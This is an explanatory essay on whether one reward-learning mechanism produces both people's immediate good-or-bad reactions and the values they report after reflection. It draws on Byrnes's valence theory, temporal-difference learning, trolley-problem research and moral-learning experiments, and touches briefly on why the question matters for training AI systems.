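# Whether one mechanism can explain both people's immediate reactions and the values they later report

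## The two things to be explained, and what "one mechanism" could mean

People judge things to be good or bad in two ways that often disagree. They react within moments of encountering a thing or thinking of it. Later, if at all, they form a considered view about what is worth caring about, which they usually try to put into words when asked what they value. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers have long studied the gap between the two, as have, more recently, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend and would wish. The best-developed theories treat the quick reaction as a product of learning from reward, but they explain less about how a considered view forms or comes to guide what a person does. One appealing proposal is that whatever produces the reaction also produces the considered view, so no second explanation is needed, though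 its defenders and critics do not always mean the same thing by it.

### A recoil and a stated value

In an invented case, Ruth gets a letter from the council, which wants to turn the empty house at the end of her street into a hostel for people coming out of prison. Her stomach tightens before she finishes reading the sentence. Over the next week she keeps rereading the letter and thinking about break-ins, about a cousin who left prison and could not find a landlord, and about what sort of neighbour she would be if she fought the plan. By the weekend she has decided that people who have served their sentences ought to get a fair start, and that this matters to her even when it is inconvenient. On Monday a student asks what she values in a community, and she answers "second chances". On Thursday a neighbour brings a petition against the hostel, and she signs it.

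The tightening in her stomach is an immediate reaction, a quick sense that something is good or bad before deliberate thought. Her conclusion at the weekend is a reflective value, something a person endorses as worth caring about after thinking it over. What she told the student is a reported value, and the signature is behaviour.

The reflective value and the reported value are distinct, but they are easy to confuse because the report is often the only evidence of the reflective value. Ruth could have said "second chances" without thinking about the matter, just because decent people say such things. She could also have concluded that she opposed the hostel and kept quiet about it.

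Writers on the subject use the word "values" for different links in this chain. The psychologist E. Tory Higgins observes that people who talk about personal values usually mean standards, or beliefs about what is desirable, which is close to the reflective value. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works from neuroscience, prefers to use the word for the report, and suggests in *Valence & Normativity* that we can learn somebody's values by asking the person and writing down the answer. Byrnes accepts that values in this sense may have little influence on conduct, so someone who values being a good friend may well be a bad one, but expects such a person to feel bad about it, deny it, avoid the question or find an excuse. If none of that happens, Byrnes concludes that the person was lying or confused, so even this definition depends on more than what the person says.

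In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, instead takes a person's values to be, roughly, whatever brings a feeling of "yumminess" or yearning when the person imagines it. Wentworth uses "Goodness" for the things other people say one should value. A commenter objected with a case much like Ruth's. On reflection, the commenter endorses helping sick friends, yet feels mostly annoyance at the thought of buying a friend's groceries and delivering them. On Wentworth's definition, helping sick friends would not be one of that person's values, which is a strange result. Byrnes replied that what Wentworth calls values are closer to what people ordinarily call desires.

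This matters in practice to anyone training an AI system. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that its models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use judgement in cases their instructions don't cover. But a system has to learn those values from some signal, and Ruth gave several. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that a system can follow an instruction accurately and still violate the user's deeper interests. According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), alignment work rarely deals explicitly with the difference between values and preferences. Its example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model that learned from human feedback. Annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the training method then reduced their judgements to a single signal, regardless of whether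 a judgement came from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that timing matters. The preferences people voice during an interaction favour their state at that moment, and they may later regret what satisfied them. The paper therefore proposes asking whether a person still supports the whole course of events when looking back later, and acknowledges that the answer depends on when they look back. If the reaction and the reflective value share an explanation, a good model of people's reactions might also yield their considered values with little extra work. If they do not, a system trained on quick reactions will learn those reactions and not the considered values.

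### What an explanation by mechanism has to supply

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a version of a widely adopted minimal definition, in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. The entry also reports a stricter standard from the philosopher James Woodward. Under this standard, a model must describe an organised set of parts and state how each part behaves in terms that still hold when someone intervenes on it. It must be possible to change what one part does without changing the others, and the model must show how the overall output would vary if someone altered a part or its input.

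The minimal definition does not require parts that can be changed independently, since the parts of real mechanisms cannot always be separated cleanly. The stricter standard is more useful here because it provides a test. If one mechanism produces both Ruth's recoil and her belief in second chances, changing a part they share should change both.

Predicting a reaction or a reported value is not enough to explain it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that people can use a falling barometer to predict a storm, but the barometer does not help explain the storm. Ruth's age and choice of newspaper might likewise predict her answer to the student without explaining how she arrived at it. Saying that she recoiled because she has an aversion to hostels does not explain the recoil either, because it only describes it again.

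Byrnes's theory does name parts. According to the introduction to the Valence series, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a valence, a positive or negative weight. A thought with strongly positive valence stays and gets stronger, and if it includes a plan to move, the movement probably follows. When the valence is strongly negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. Valence belongs to the thought, not the thing thought about. "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" may appeal to someone, while "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" may put the same person off the same trip. Byrnes also predicts that shifting the valence of every thought downwards would produce something much like depression, and that shifting it upwards would produce something like mania. These are hypotheses, but they are the kind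 of claims Woodward's standard requires.

On this theory, the weights have two sources. The first is an innate drive, a genetically built circuit that marks some situations as good, such as eating when hungry, or bad, such as pain. Reward is the signal an innate drive sends at a given moment. The second source is learned value, the brain's estimate, based on past reward, of how good a thought, situation or action will prove. A hungry person likes the idea of walking to buy sweets, though the walk itself isn't pleasant, because similar walks have ended in sweets. If opening Twitter has often led straight to a "like", opening Twitter takes on some of the appeal of the like. Reinforcement learning, the study of how animals and machines learn from reward, has exact formulas for this kind of updating.

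### Four senses of the claim

The one-mechanism claim is that people's immediate reactions and the values they later report have the same explanation. This can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

In one sense, "one mechanism" means that the brain weighs everything on a common scale. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes compares wanting justice for the oppressed with wanting to sit down after standing too long, and holds that both wants consist of positive valence, which is why they can compete. Ruth's dread and her sense of fairness would then have been weighed on the same scale when the neighbour held out the pen. This claim can become true by definition. Byrnes says that the link between positive valence and action should feel almost tautological. If Ruth signed, the thought of signing must have had positive valence. The claim has content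 only because it asserts that thoughts are kept or discarded by one particular signal in the brain, which somebody could in principle find and alter. Even then, different processes could set the values on the shared scale, just as an auction house and a wheat exchange both quote prices in dollars but arrive at them differently.

A bolder claim is that immediate reactions and later reported values come from the same process. On this view, Ruth's week of thinking repeated many times the process behind her reaction in the first second. Byrnes argues that thinking longer about a possibility means having more thoughts about it, each with its own snap assessment. In *Reflective and Impulsive Determinants of Social Behavior*, the psychologists Fritz Strack and Roland Deutsch instead assume two systems with different operating principles. The impulsive system works through associations and motivational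 orientations, while the reflective system decides on the basis of knowledge about facts and values. Experiments should be able to distinguish the two views. If there is one process, whatever disturbs snap assessments should disturb deliberation at every step, whereas with two systems it may be possible to disturb one and largely spare the other. Even if there is only one process, understanding a single snap assessment would not tell us what values a person will report after many of them, just as understanding one step of long division does not give the answer to a particular problem.

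The claim can also be that the brain learned both from the same source, whatever the two are like now. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates the question of how a capacity came about from the question of how it works, and a shared origin answers only the first. Byrnes traces all valence, including in moral reasoning, to innate drives. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner make a similar case in their shard theory. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile activates a person's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. On this theory, values are influences on decision-making that form through such events and become active in particular contexts.

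If either account is right, Ruth learned both her dread and her fairness through reward. This does not mean her fairness is really an appetite. Byrnes insists that innate drives are not goals, since a goal such as getting out of debt consists of concepts a person has to learn. Two things learned in the same way can also work by different processes. A pianist, for example, learns both to play from memory and to sight-read by practising, but uses a different process for each.

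In the loosest sense, "one mechanism" means one theory that covers both immediate reactions and reported values. Strack and Deutsch reject a single process, but their model meets this definition because it explains social behaviour as the joint result of two interacting systems, which may work together or against each other. Byrnes's wider picture of the brain also has two main parts. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, in Asterisk, describes one subsystem that learns during life and a mostly hardwired one that steers the learning by supplying the reward. Since any two theories can be combined and called one, the label is informative only if the theory specifies how its parts affect each other, and in particular which prevails when they conflict.

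A smoker who wants to quit shows how the senses differ. The thought of a cigarette has positive valence, the thought of being someone who craves cigarettes has negative valence, and the two compete on one scale. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes rejects the common view that the craving comes from human nature and the wish to quit from reason, but concedes that it is partly right. Byrnes thinks that the desires people endorse in themselves come mostly from one part of the reward system, and that the rest of the system mostly produces urges. Byrnes calls that part Approval Reward, a proposed innate drive that makes the real or imagined approval of admired people feel good.

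So the claim of shared origin is true if "origin" means the reward system as a whole, but largely false if it means a particular innate drive. Woodward's test shows the difference. On Byrnes's account, weakening only Approval Reward should leave the craving about as strong as before, but much of the wish to be rid of it should fade.

### What a theory of the whole chain must predict

A theory can fit almost any week of Ruth's life after the fact. To explain the whole chain, from the letter to the petition and beyond, it would have to predict five things in advance.

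1. The first reaction. Ruth has never lived near such a hostel, so the theory must show how past experience carries over to something new, and how strong the resulting reaction will be.

2. How the reaction shifts with further thought. This means predicting which considerations come to mind, how far each one moves her, and when she stops. Byrnes doubts that reflection must settle at any well-defined point. Once people start to like a certain way of thinking, the liking changes their later steps, so the outcome may depend on the order of the thoughts, or they may go round in circles.

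3. What she reports. Speaking is itself an action, and Byrnes notes that a person about to speak is thinking mainly of saying the words and of how the listener will take them. The student and the neighbour might get different answers from Ruth on the same afternoon, with no change in what she thinks of the hostel.

4. When the report governs behaviour. Her answer on Monday did not stop her signing on Thursday. With the student standing beside her, it might have. It is not enough for a theory to allow that stated values sometimes matter; it has to identify the conditions under which they do.

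5. How behaviour alters later reactions. Having signed, Ruth may grow surer that the hostel is dangerous. Or she may feel ashamed enough to volunteer there once it opens, and find after a month that the word "hostel" no longer makes her stomach tighten. In either case her next immediate reaction starts from a different place, and the chain has become a loop.

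## How reward learning produces an immediate reaction

A theory of Ruth's recoil from the letter has to explain how experience gives things a value, and how the brain can then produce a value for something new almost at once. Researchers have a precise rule for the first, but their answers to the second are more tentative.

### The temporal-difference rule

Temporal-difference learning is a method, used in both machine learning and neuroscience, for improving predictions of reward a little at a time. The learner stores a value for each situation, an estimate of how much reward will follow from it, and revises the estimate after each step:

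V ← V + a(r + gV′ − V)

V is the stored value of the situation the learner has just left, r is the reward that came with the step, and V′ is the stored value of the next situation. The discount factor g sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward, and the learning rate a sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Both are between 0 and 1. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the learner expected.

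Suppose someone discovers a canteen that serves a good stew. Each bowl brings a reward of 10, with a = 0.5, g = 1 and V′ = 0 because nothing of value follows. The stew's value starts at 0. The first bowl raises it to 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5, the second to 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5, and the third to 7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75. Each bowl closes half the remaining gap between the stew's value and the reward, so the value rises less each time.

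The V′ term passes value back to whatever comes before the reward. Walking through the canteen door brings no reward itself, and the door gains no value on the first visit because the stew's value is still 0. On the second visit the door's value rises to 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and on the third to 2.5 + 0.5 × (7.5 − 2.5) = 5. The person now feels a pull on seeing the door, before seeing any food.

Recordings from animals fit this picture fairly well. In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who has built computational models of the brain's reward system, describes a typical experiment. A red light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. As the mouse learns, its dopamine system responds more and more to the light and stops responding to the pellet. If the light predicts food only half the time, the light and the pellet each produce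 roughly half the response. Herd also notes a departure from the simple rule. Four pellets produce a large response in an animal that has never had more than four, but only about 40% of that response in one that has recently had ten.

If a friend warns the person that today's stew has gone off, the stored value stays at 8.75 and the smell is as inviting as before, because the rule changes V only after a step the person has actually taken. If the person eats the stew anyway and becomes ill, which counts as a reward of −10, the value falls to 8.75 + 0.5 × (−10 − 8.75) = −0.625. This kind of learning is called model-free because it assigns value to an action or situation directly from past results, without predicting the consequences. Model-based learning evaluates an action by using a model of how the world works to predict its consequences. A model-based estimate for eating the stew would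 drop from 10 to −10 as soon as the person believed the friend.

Animals have both model-free and model-based systems. In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?*, Ayars (2016) cites an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. After eating their fill, rats with brain damage that stopped the model-based system from guiding their behaviour kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. A person who knows a stew is bad but still finds that it smells delicious is in a milder version of the same state.

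Real food aversions do not follow the simple rule exactly. In *On Valence* (2023), the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a person who wakes up vomiting after eating a chicken salad and may be unable to bear the thought of chicken for weeks. A single episode is enough to produce the aversion, even though hours and many other events separate the meal from the sickness. Carruthers explains that the brain searches memory for the most likely cause among recently eaten foods. That search depends on some grasp of what causes sickness, so even this very basic reaction does not come purely from passing value back one step at a time.

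### Byrnes's account of valence

Byrnes applies this kind of learning to thoughts. *Valence & Normativity* describes how innate drives and learned value together determine a thought's valence. The brain predicts the valence from that of similar thoughts in the past. This prediction becomes the actual valence, which Byrnes calls a self-fulfilling prophecy, unless an innate drive overrides it. When that happens, later predictions move towards the valence the drive produced.

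A learned aversion can therefore last a long time without fresh evidence, since little corrects a guess that nothing overrides. It can also change without any new outside event. Byrnes holds that when one thought regularly leads to another, the earlier thought takes on some of the later one's value. The reluctant gym-goer who keeps switching between thoughts of the New Year's resolution and thoughts of the cold, noisy gym will find the resolution a little less inspiring and the gym a little less off-putting.

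To explain reactions to new things, Byrnes proposes that the guess is roughly additive. A thought consists of parts, each with its own learned value, and the guess is something like a weighted average:

guess ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is the learned value of one part, and each w depends on how much attention that part gets. Byrnes's example is the thought of a teddy bear on one's bed, whose valence depends on the values of this bear, teddy bears in general, fuzzy things and things on the bed. The same formula applies to the stew. With invented values of 8.75 for "stew" and −20 for "spoiled", equal attention to both gives about −5.6. The friend's warning can therefore make the reaction negative at once without changing the value of "stew". If the smell keeps nine-tenths of the person's attention on "stew", the sum is about +5.9, and the stew still appeals.

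Ruth's recoil is then easy to explain. She had no stored value for a hostel on her street, but she had values for "prison", "strangers" and "my street", and reading the letter combined them. This may also be why her immediate reaction was a poor guide to what she thought later that week. Byrnes calls the valence of a broad concept a learned heuristic that makes any plan involving the concept more or less attractive, but "prison" covers too many different things for one value to suit them all.

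Additivity has trouble explaining why people who hate an enemy more also enjoy the thought of the enemy's defeat more. If "enemy" and "defeat" both have negative values, no weighted average of the two can be positive. Byrnes revised this part of the account in June 2026 so that only the guess is roughly additive, and the actual valence can differ from it whenever an innate drive overrides it. Byrnes thinks social drives override the guess about the enemy's defeat, but explains the pleasant thought of avoiding a traffic jam differently. The person may mostly be imagining clear roads, which are good in themselves, or may be switching between thinking of the jam and thinking of the relief of escaping it. Byrnes is unsure of the details.

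The revision makes the account more plausible but harder to test. An override could explain any reaction that isn't the sum of the reactions to the parts, and Byrnes says that once a drive overrides the guess, "all bets are off". To test additivity, an experimenter would need independent evidence that a drive was active, either from brain recordings or from a worked-out list of drives and their triggers. Without that evidence, additivity remains a reasonable first guess about how people react to new combinations of familiar things.

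### What valence measures

Byrnes describes valence as a control signal, whereas Carruthers thinks it carries information. Carruthers defends evaluativism, the view that positive and negative valence represent how good or bad something is for the organism, much as people can see roughly how many things are in front of them without counting. The rival view, imperativism, treats valence as a command about the experience itself: "more of this!" or "less of this!"

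Carruthers argues that scientific models of learning and choice already use values, so commands add nothing to them. Brain evidence supports the same conclusion. Commands ought to involve regions that plan movement or keep goals active, but researchers find valence signals mainly in other networks, which link the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, with deeper structures such as the ventral striatum and the amygdala. People also stare at gruesome roadside accidents, though a command for less of the experience ought to make them look away.

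The accident is also awkward for Byrnes, because strongly negative valence is supposed to make the brain drop a thought. The introduction to the Valence series attributes cases like anxious rumination and pain to a separate mechanism, "involuntary attention". Carruthers needs no separate mechanism, since on evaluativism good and bad things both attract attention because they matter to the organism. In an experiment that dulled negative valence, people should stare less at the accident if Carruthers is right, and about as much as before if Byrnes is.

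Byrnes and Carruthers also differ over the common scale. Byrnes treats valence as a single number that can be positive or negative. Carruthers says that largely distinct networks process good and bad, so the two do not lie on one line with a midpoint, although people can still weigh one against the other.

If valence represents value, it can be wrong, as a value of 8.75 is wrong for a spoiled stew. But Carruthers means adaptive value, which belongs to the things natural selection has made rewarding, such as food when we are hungry or signs of admiration from others, and to whatever experience has linked to them. Ruth could learn about likely danger and advantage from a perfectly accurate reaction, but she would need to know more than that to decide what she endorses. Carruthers accepts that beliefs can shape the reaction. Wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good, and a leap from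 an aeroplane may be terrifying or exhilarating depending on whether the person believes the parachute works.

Herd makes the bolder claim that human values are themselves learned estimates of future reward. In actor-critic learning, an actor selects actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow and uses that estimate to train the actor. Herd suggests that when people say they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release because the critic has learned to expect reward from it. The value someone reports and the pull of the canteen door would then both come from the critic's learned estimates. Herd acknowledges that this is an extrapolation, since the precise data come from animals predicting rewards a few seconds ahead, and nobody has direct data on how the critic handles abstract ideas.

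A commenter objected that heroin would greatly excite their reward system, but that it would be wrong to say they prefer heroin. They argued that a person's reward circuitry alone does not contain enough information to learn that person's values, because the rejection of heroin is stored in the actor, as a result of a particular life. Herd answered that people avoid heroin because they foresee withdrawal and squalor, to which the critic assigns a very negative value. Part of the objection fails because it confuses the reward from heroin (r in the rule) with the learned estimate of where heroin leads (V), and Herd's claim is about the estimate. But Herd also concedes that if the consequences never come to mind, the critic will rely on the prediction that heroin will be wonderful, and that the actor probably governs what comes to mind. The critic alone therefore does not determine what a person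 values.

Another objection was that if thinking about freedom produces a reward signal, people could reward themselves all day by thinking about it. Herd proposed that the critic learns to tell imagining from doing, just as an animal can learn that a red light does not predict food when a blue light is also on. A commenter doubted that this was realistic and thought that such an open-ended critic would short-circuit unless survival needs or built-in social motives constrained it. Herd replied that someone who daydreams about meat all afternoon is hungry by evening, and learns from that. This is convincing for meat, but less so for Herd's freedom example, in which a person argues about freedom online for months, runs out of money, and then values the arguing less, and perhaps the concept too. Running out of money is a good reason to argue less, but it has no bearing on whether freedom is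 worth caring about.

### The trolley cases

Moral reactions are harder to explain than reactions to food, because people treat them as judgements about what anyone may do. Much of the research uses two imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Although each action kills one person to save five, most people accept diverting the trolley, while about 90 per cent think it impermissible to push the man, according to a figure Ayars cites.

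The psychologist Joshua Greene attributes the difference to two processes. Harming somebody up close sets off an automatic emotional reaction, which overrides the controlled reasoning that five lives outweigh one. Flipping a switch arouses little emotion, so people follow the reasoning. Researchers call the choice to sacrifice one person "utilitarian", after the ethical theory that judges acts by their results, and the refusal "deontological", after theories that judge acts by rules.

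Fiery Cushman, another psychologist, thinks the contrast between emotion and reasoning is too crude. As Ayars explains, Cushman's point is that people not only calculate that five is more than one but also feel that saving five is better, so both choices involve feeling. Cushman instead distinguishes two kinds of learning by what people attach value to. In model-based learning, they value outcomes, which favours saving the five. In model-free learning, they value actions by how those actions have turned out before. Pushing people has usually led to tears or punishment, whereas flipping switches has not. People can also learn this by watching others.

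Cushman and colleagues tested part of this by asking people to imitate violent acts, such as smacking a baby doll against a table or pointing a fake gun at the experimenter. Participants' blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, even though they knew the acts were harmless. Doing these things was more aversive than watching them, which suggests that people were averse to the action itself rather than to an imagined result. In a later study, people who disliked the idea of stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrificing one person to save five. Distress at the thought of seeing a footballer break a leg did not predict their answers.

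In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) adds a Pavlovian system, which responds to expected good or bad events with reflexes such as approaching, withdrawing or freezing. People can learn what to expect, but the reflexes are fixed. In Crockett's account, the three systems act like experts voting on an action, and the choice reflects their combined vote. Crockett compares pushing the man with using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. The outcomes are the same, but two of the systems vote more strongly against pushing because it has led to worse results in the past and brings to mind screams and gore.

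The Pavlovian system can also explain why people judge harm used as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. Crockett treats model-based thinking as a search through a tree of possible outcomes, which the Pavlovian system cuts short, or "prunes", when the search reaches something aversive. Suppose that five lives saved count as +5 and one death as −1, and that pruning halves the weight of everything on the affected branch. When the man is on a side track, his death lies on a branch of its own, and the total is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. When his body has to stop the trolley, the rescue lies beyond his death on the same branch, and the total is 0.5 × (5 − 1) = 2. The numbers are only illustrative, but pruning of this kind could make two acts with identical results feel different to someone trying to judge by results.

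### Three objections from Ayars

Ayars objects to Cushman's version on the grounds that people find many actions aversive without thinking them wrong. Ayars imagines Sam, who goes to the same coffee shop every morning until an armed robber threatens the customers. Model-free learning should make going to cafés deeply unpleasant for Sam, but Sam is unlikely to suspect other customers of doing wrong by being there. Cushman's participants presumably didn't think it wrong to smack a doll, either. Ayars suggests that a moral judgement also requires recognizing that an act breaks a rule. The stage-knife result does not rule this out, since people who take a rule against harm especially seriously might both be averse to pretend stabbing and condemn the push.

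Ayars then argues that if condemnation of the push comes from experience, people with different experience should judge differently. Boys use more physical force than girls and see more of it on screen, but a study of 8,778 people found men only slightly more willing than women to sacrifice one person. Exposure to violence varies a great deal between cultures, but their judgments differ little or not at all. Children as young as three also condemn the push. People judge pushing the man with a long pole to be just as bad, even though this is an unusual way to hurt someone. Cushman could reply that a small amount of experience is enough and that nearly everyone gets it early. Ayars accepts that this would answer the objection, but asks for evidence of such a threshold.

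The last objection concerns intention. Cushman says that the goal of harming a person has a worse history than the goal of diverting a train. Ayars replies that Cushman's account has to explain why people condemn harm as a means more than harm as a side effect, so it needs intended harm to have a worse history than harm that someone foresaw and caused anyway. But the victim is hurt either way, and people usually get blamed for damage they knew they would cause. A child who grabs a toy from a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall off, still gets told off. Ayars notes that this objection applies less to Crockett, whose account relies on pruning rather than on a difference in history.

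### Experiments on moral learning

Since then, several groups have studied moral learning directly, mostly with versions of the two-step task. In this task, a first choice usually leads to one situation but sometimes, by chance, to another, and either situation can end well or badly. A model-free learner repeats a first choice that ended well, however it got there, while a model-based learner takes the route into account. If a good result came by the rare route, the model-based learner switches to the other first choice, because that is the better way to reach the result again.

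In *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020), 36 people made a total of 9,792 choices between images that could lead to an electric shock, for themselves in some blocks and for a stranger in others. Each image led on by its usual route about 70 per cent of the time and by a rare route otherwise. On a scale from 0 for purely model-free learning to 1 for purely model-based, participants averaged 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. The difference arose because people were quicker to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger, even if the shock had come by the rare route. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum tracked prediction errors equally for both recipients, while activity in and around the thalamus distinguished between them.

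Further analyses gave Cushman and Crockett mixed support. People who rejected harming one person to help several tended to be more model-free when learning to protect the stranger (r = 0.37), but with 36 participants the confidence interval is wide, from 0.05 to 0.62. Lockwood and colleagues also asked participants how wrong various harmful acts were. Under the theory, model-free learners should base their answers on how unpleasant the act would be to perform. Instead, several signs of model-free learning were associated with attention to how much the victim would suffer. One explanation is that model-free learning responds strongly to whatever has just happened, which in this task was somebody's pain. None of this tests Ayars's point about learning history, because the experimenters compared people who learned differently and did not vary their past experiences.

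In *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), including Cushman, put a moral dilemma into the task itself, because choosing between abstract images is not much like facing one. In each of 125 rounds, 130 participants directed a runaway wagon full of pathogens and explosives. One track led to a reservoir, where an explosion would infect about 100 people with a disease that kills around 2 per cent. The railway had closed the other track, and a colleague was working on it. Sending the wagon to the reservoir followed the rules and spared the colleague, but the closed track put fewer lives at risk. In 30 per cent of rounds a computer error sent the wagon the wrong way, and whichever track it took, there was a chance that nobody would be hurt.

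The researchers modelled the learning with a simple rule related to temporal-difference learning. Suppose a participant chooses the closed track, but an error sends the wagon to the reservoir and everyone survives. If all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the reward is 1, model-free learning raises the value of choosing the closed track to 0.5. Model-based learning instead assigns the 0.5 to the reservoir itself, which makes choosing the closed track worth 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and choosing the reservoir worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

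Participants seem to have used both kinds of learning. When the wagon went where they sent it, they repeated their choice 90.2 per cent of the time after a good outcome and 87.0 per cent after a bad one. When the computer made an error, the figures were 88.6 and 88.7 per cent, as expected if the two kinds of learning roughly cancelled out. These effects are small, since people mostly repeated their choice whatever happened. The average weight on model-based learning was 45 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have learned about particular tracks or keys rather than the merits of following rules.

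*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2026) provides better evidence that people learn about ways of deciding. In four experiments with a total of 2,328 participants, people made 13 choices in realistic dilemmas, each between an option that a moral rule prescribed and one that cost-benefit reasoning favoured. They saw the consequences of each choice before making the next. Participants shifted towards whichever approach had worked out better, and computational modelling indicated that many of them were learning about the approach in general rather than about specific actions. According to the paper's abstract, the learning carried over to donation decisions with real stakes and to moral convictions outside the experiment. In an earlier version, *Learning from Consequences Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules vs. Cost-Benefit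 Reasoning* (2023), it carried over to answers on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a questionnaire about, for example, whether it is right to harm an innocent person to help several others.

So learning from outcomes can change what people say is right, at least shortly afterwards. This partly meets Ayars's demand for evidence that different histories produce different judgements, since the experimenters controlled the history. It also makes the near-universal verdict on the footbridge case more puzzling. If 13 outcomes can shift a person's convictions, we might expect a lifetime of varied experience to produce more disagreement about the push. Perhaps it doesn't because almost nobody sees a push like that turn out well.

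The experiments do not show how an unpleasant experience turns into a sense of wrongness, so they do not resolve the problem of Sam's coffee shop. Feedback from other people may be part of the answer. *Moral decision making on the fly* describes two experiments in which participants learned new moral rules from corrections to their decisions. Participants could learn from a correction that somebody considered the act wrong, but Sam learned nothing like that from the robbery. Neither the shocks nor the wagon separated harm as a means from harm as a side effect, so Ayars's objection to Cushman about intention still stands.

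The reward in these experiments depended on moral standards the participants already had. UC Irvine's *Learning How to Make Moral Decisions* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Lieder, says that participants came to rely more on the strategy that had produced morally better consequences "in their view", so they had to judge the outcomes before they could learn from them. The talk also covers evidence that attention controls this learning, so what people learn depends on whether they notice how their past actions affected distant others. Reward learning can explain how people with such standards come to trust rules or calculation, but the experiments don't show where the standards came from or whether people would keep them after thinking about them for longer.

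## What happens when a person thinks for longer

Ruth recoiled from the council's letter at once, but she did not arrive at "second chances" until the weekend. The experiments on moral learning provide little evidence about what happens between a first reaction and a considered answer. One view is that deliberation is a separate process that checks the quick reaction and sometimes corrects it. Byrnes holds instead that deliberation is only a series of further quick evaluations.

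### Correction, or more of the same

The correction view comes from research on reasoning errors. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The first price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Psychologists often attribute the first answer to System 1, which is fast and effortless, and the second to System 2, which is slow and effortful. People avoid effort, so they often stop at the first answer. Similarly, in Greene's account of the trolley cases, the refusal is the quick answer and the utilitarian choice is the slow one.

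Thinking for longer does not guarantee a better answer. De Neys (2020) makes this point in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, describing an experiment in which people judged whether sums such as (32 − 8) / 4 leave a remainder. A shortcut often works, because sums made up of even numbers usually leave none. On problems where the shortcut gave the right answer, people who scored lower on tests of cognitive capacity did better than those who scored higher, who tended to work through every step and make slips. Similarly, a week of thought makes Ruth's belief in second chances more considered than her recoil, but not necessarily wiser.

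In Byrnes's account, thinking for longer produces further immediate reactions, without a separate process that corrects the first one. *Valence & Normativity* compares judging whether something is good with judging whether it is likely. A claim immediately strikes us as plausible or implausible, and we may change our minds after thinking about it more, but the later thoughts come with snap judgements of plausibility too. Byrnes thinks moral reasoning works like this. Someone trying to work out the right thing to do might picture a child suffering, then think "I should trust my gut more", then wonder what friends would think. Each thought attracts or repels the person to some degree. When the resulting preferences conflict, the person has more thoughts in which those preferences compete, and the brain keeps learning throughout.

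Byrnes imagines somebody insisting that trousers should have an even number of belt loops, because otherwise the number would be odd, to show that every step depends on valence. The listener doesn't care whether the number is odd, so the reason doesn't motivate them. "The oppressed masses will get justice" does, because the listener already finds the idea appealing. This is a good argument that reasoning can't motivate anyone without something they already care about. But it doesn't show that one process does all the evaluating. A defender of two systems can accept the argument, since System 2 also needs a goal.

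Byrnes's account implies that people spend too little time on how their hopeful plans might fail, because they tend to drop unpleasant thoughts. They can sometimes get round this by thinking about a good outcome to aim for instead, as when someone who can't bear to think of losing a war thinks about winning it. Ruth might then find it easier to plan for a safe street than to work out how likely a break-in is, unless anxiety keeps her attention on the break-in. Her conclusion would depend partly on which thoughts she could bear to pursue.

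The correction view also has trouble explaining how people know when to deliberate. The usual explanation is that System 2 steps in when its answer conflicts with System 1's. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, points out that this is circular, because System 2 would already have to be running to have an answer. A third system that compared the two answers would have nothing to compare until System 2 had finished. If both systems ran all the time, people would waste effort on easy problems and have to wait for the slow system before they could rely on the fast one.

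Byrnes can avoid the circle, because "I will think carefully, rather than rushing to judgment" is a thought with a valence, which the brain can keep or drop like any other. Something still has to bring that thought to mind. A clash between two quick reactions would be an obvious trigger, but that requires both sides of the dilemma to produce a quick reaction, and on the correction view of moral judgement they don't both do so.

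### Reasoning after the fact

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt gives deliberation a smaller role than either view does. He argued in 2001 that people usually reach a moral judgement by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, more like a lawyer defending a client than a judge hearing a case. In his best-known example, an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and neither regrets it. People condemn this and give reasons, such as the risk of a disabled child. When an interviewer points out that the story excludes those harms, many drop those reasons but still condemn it.

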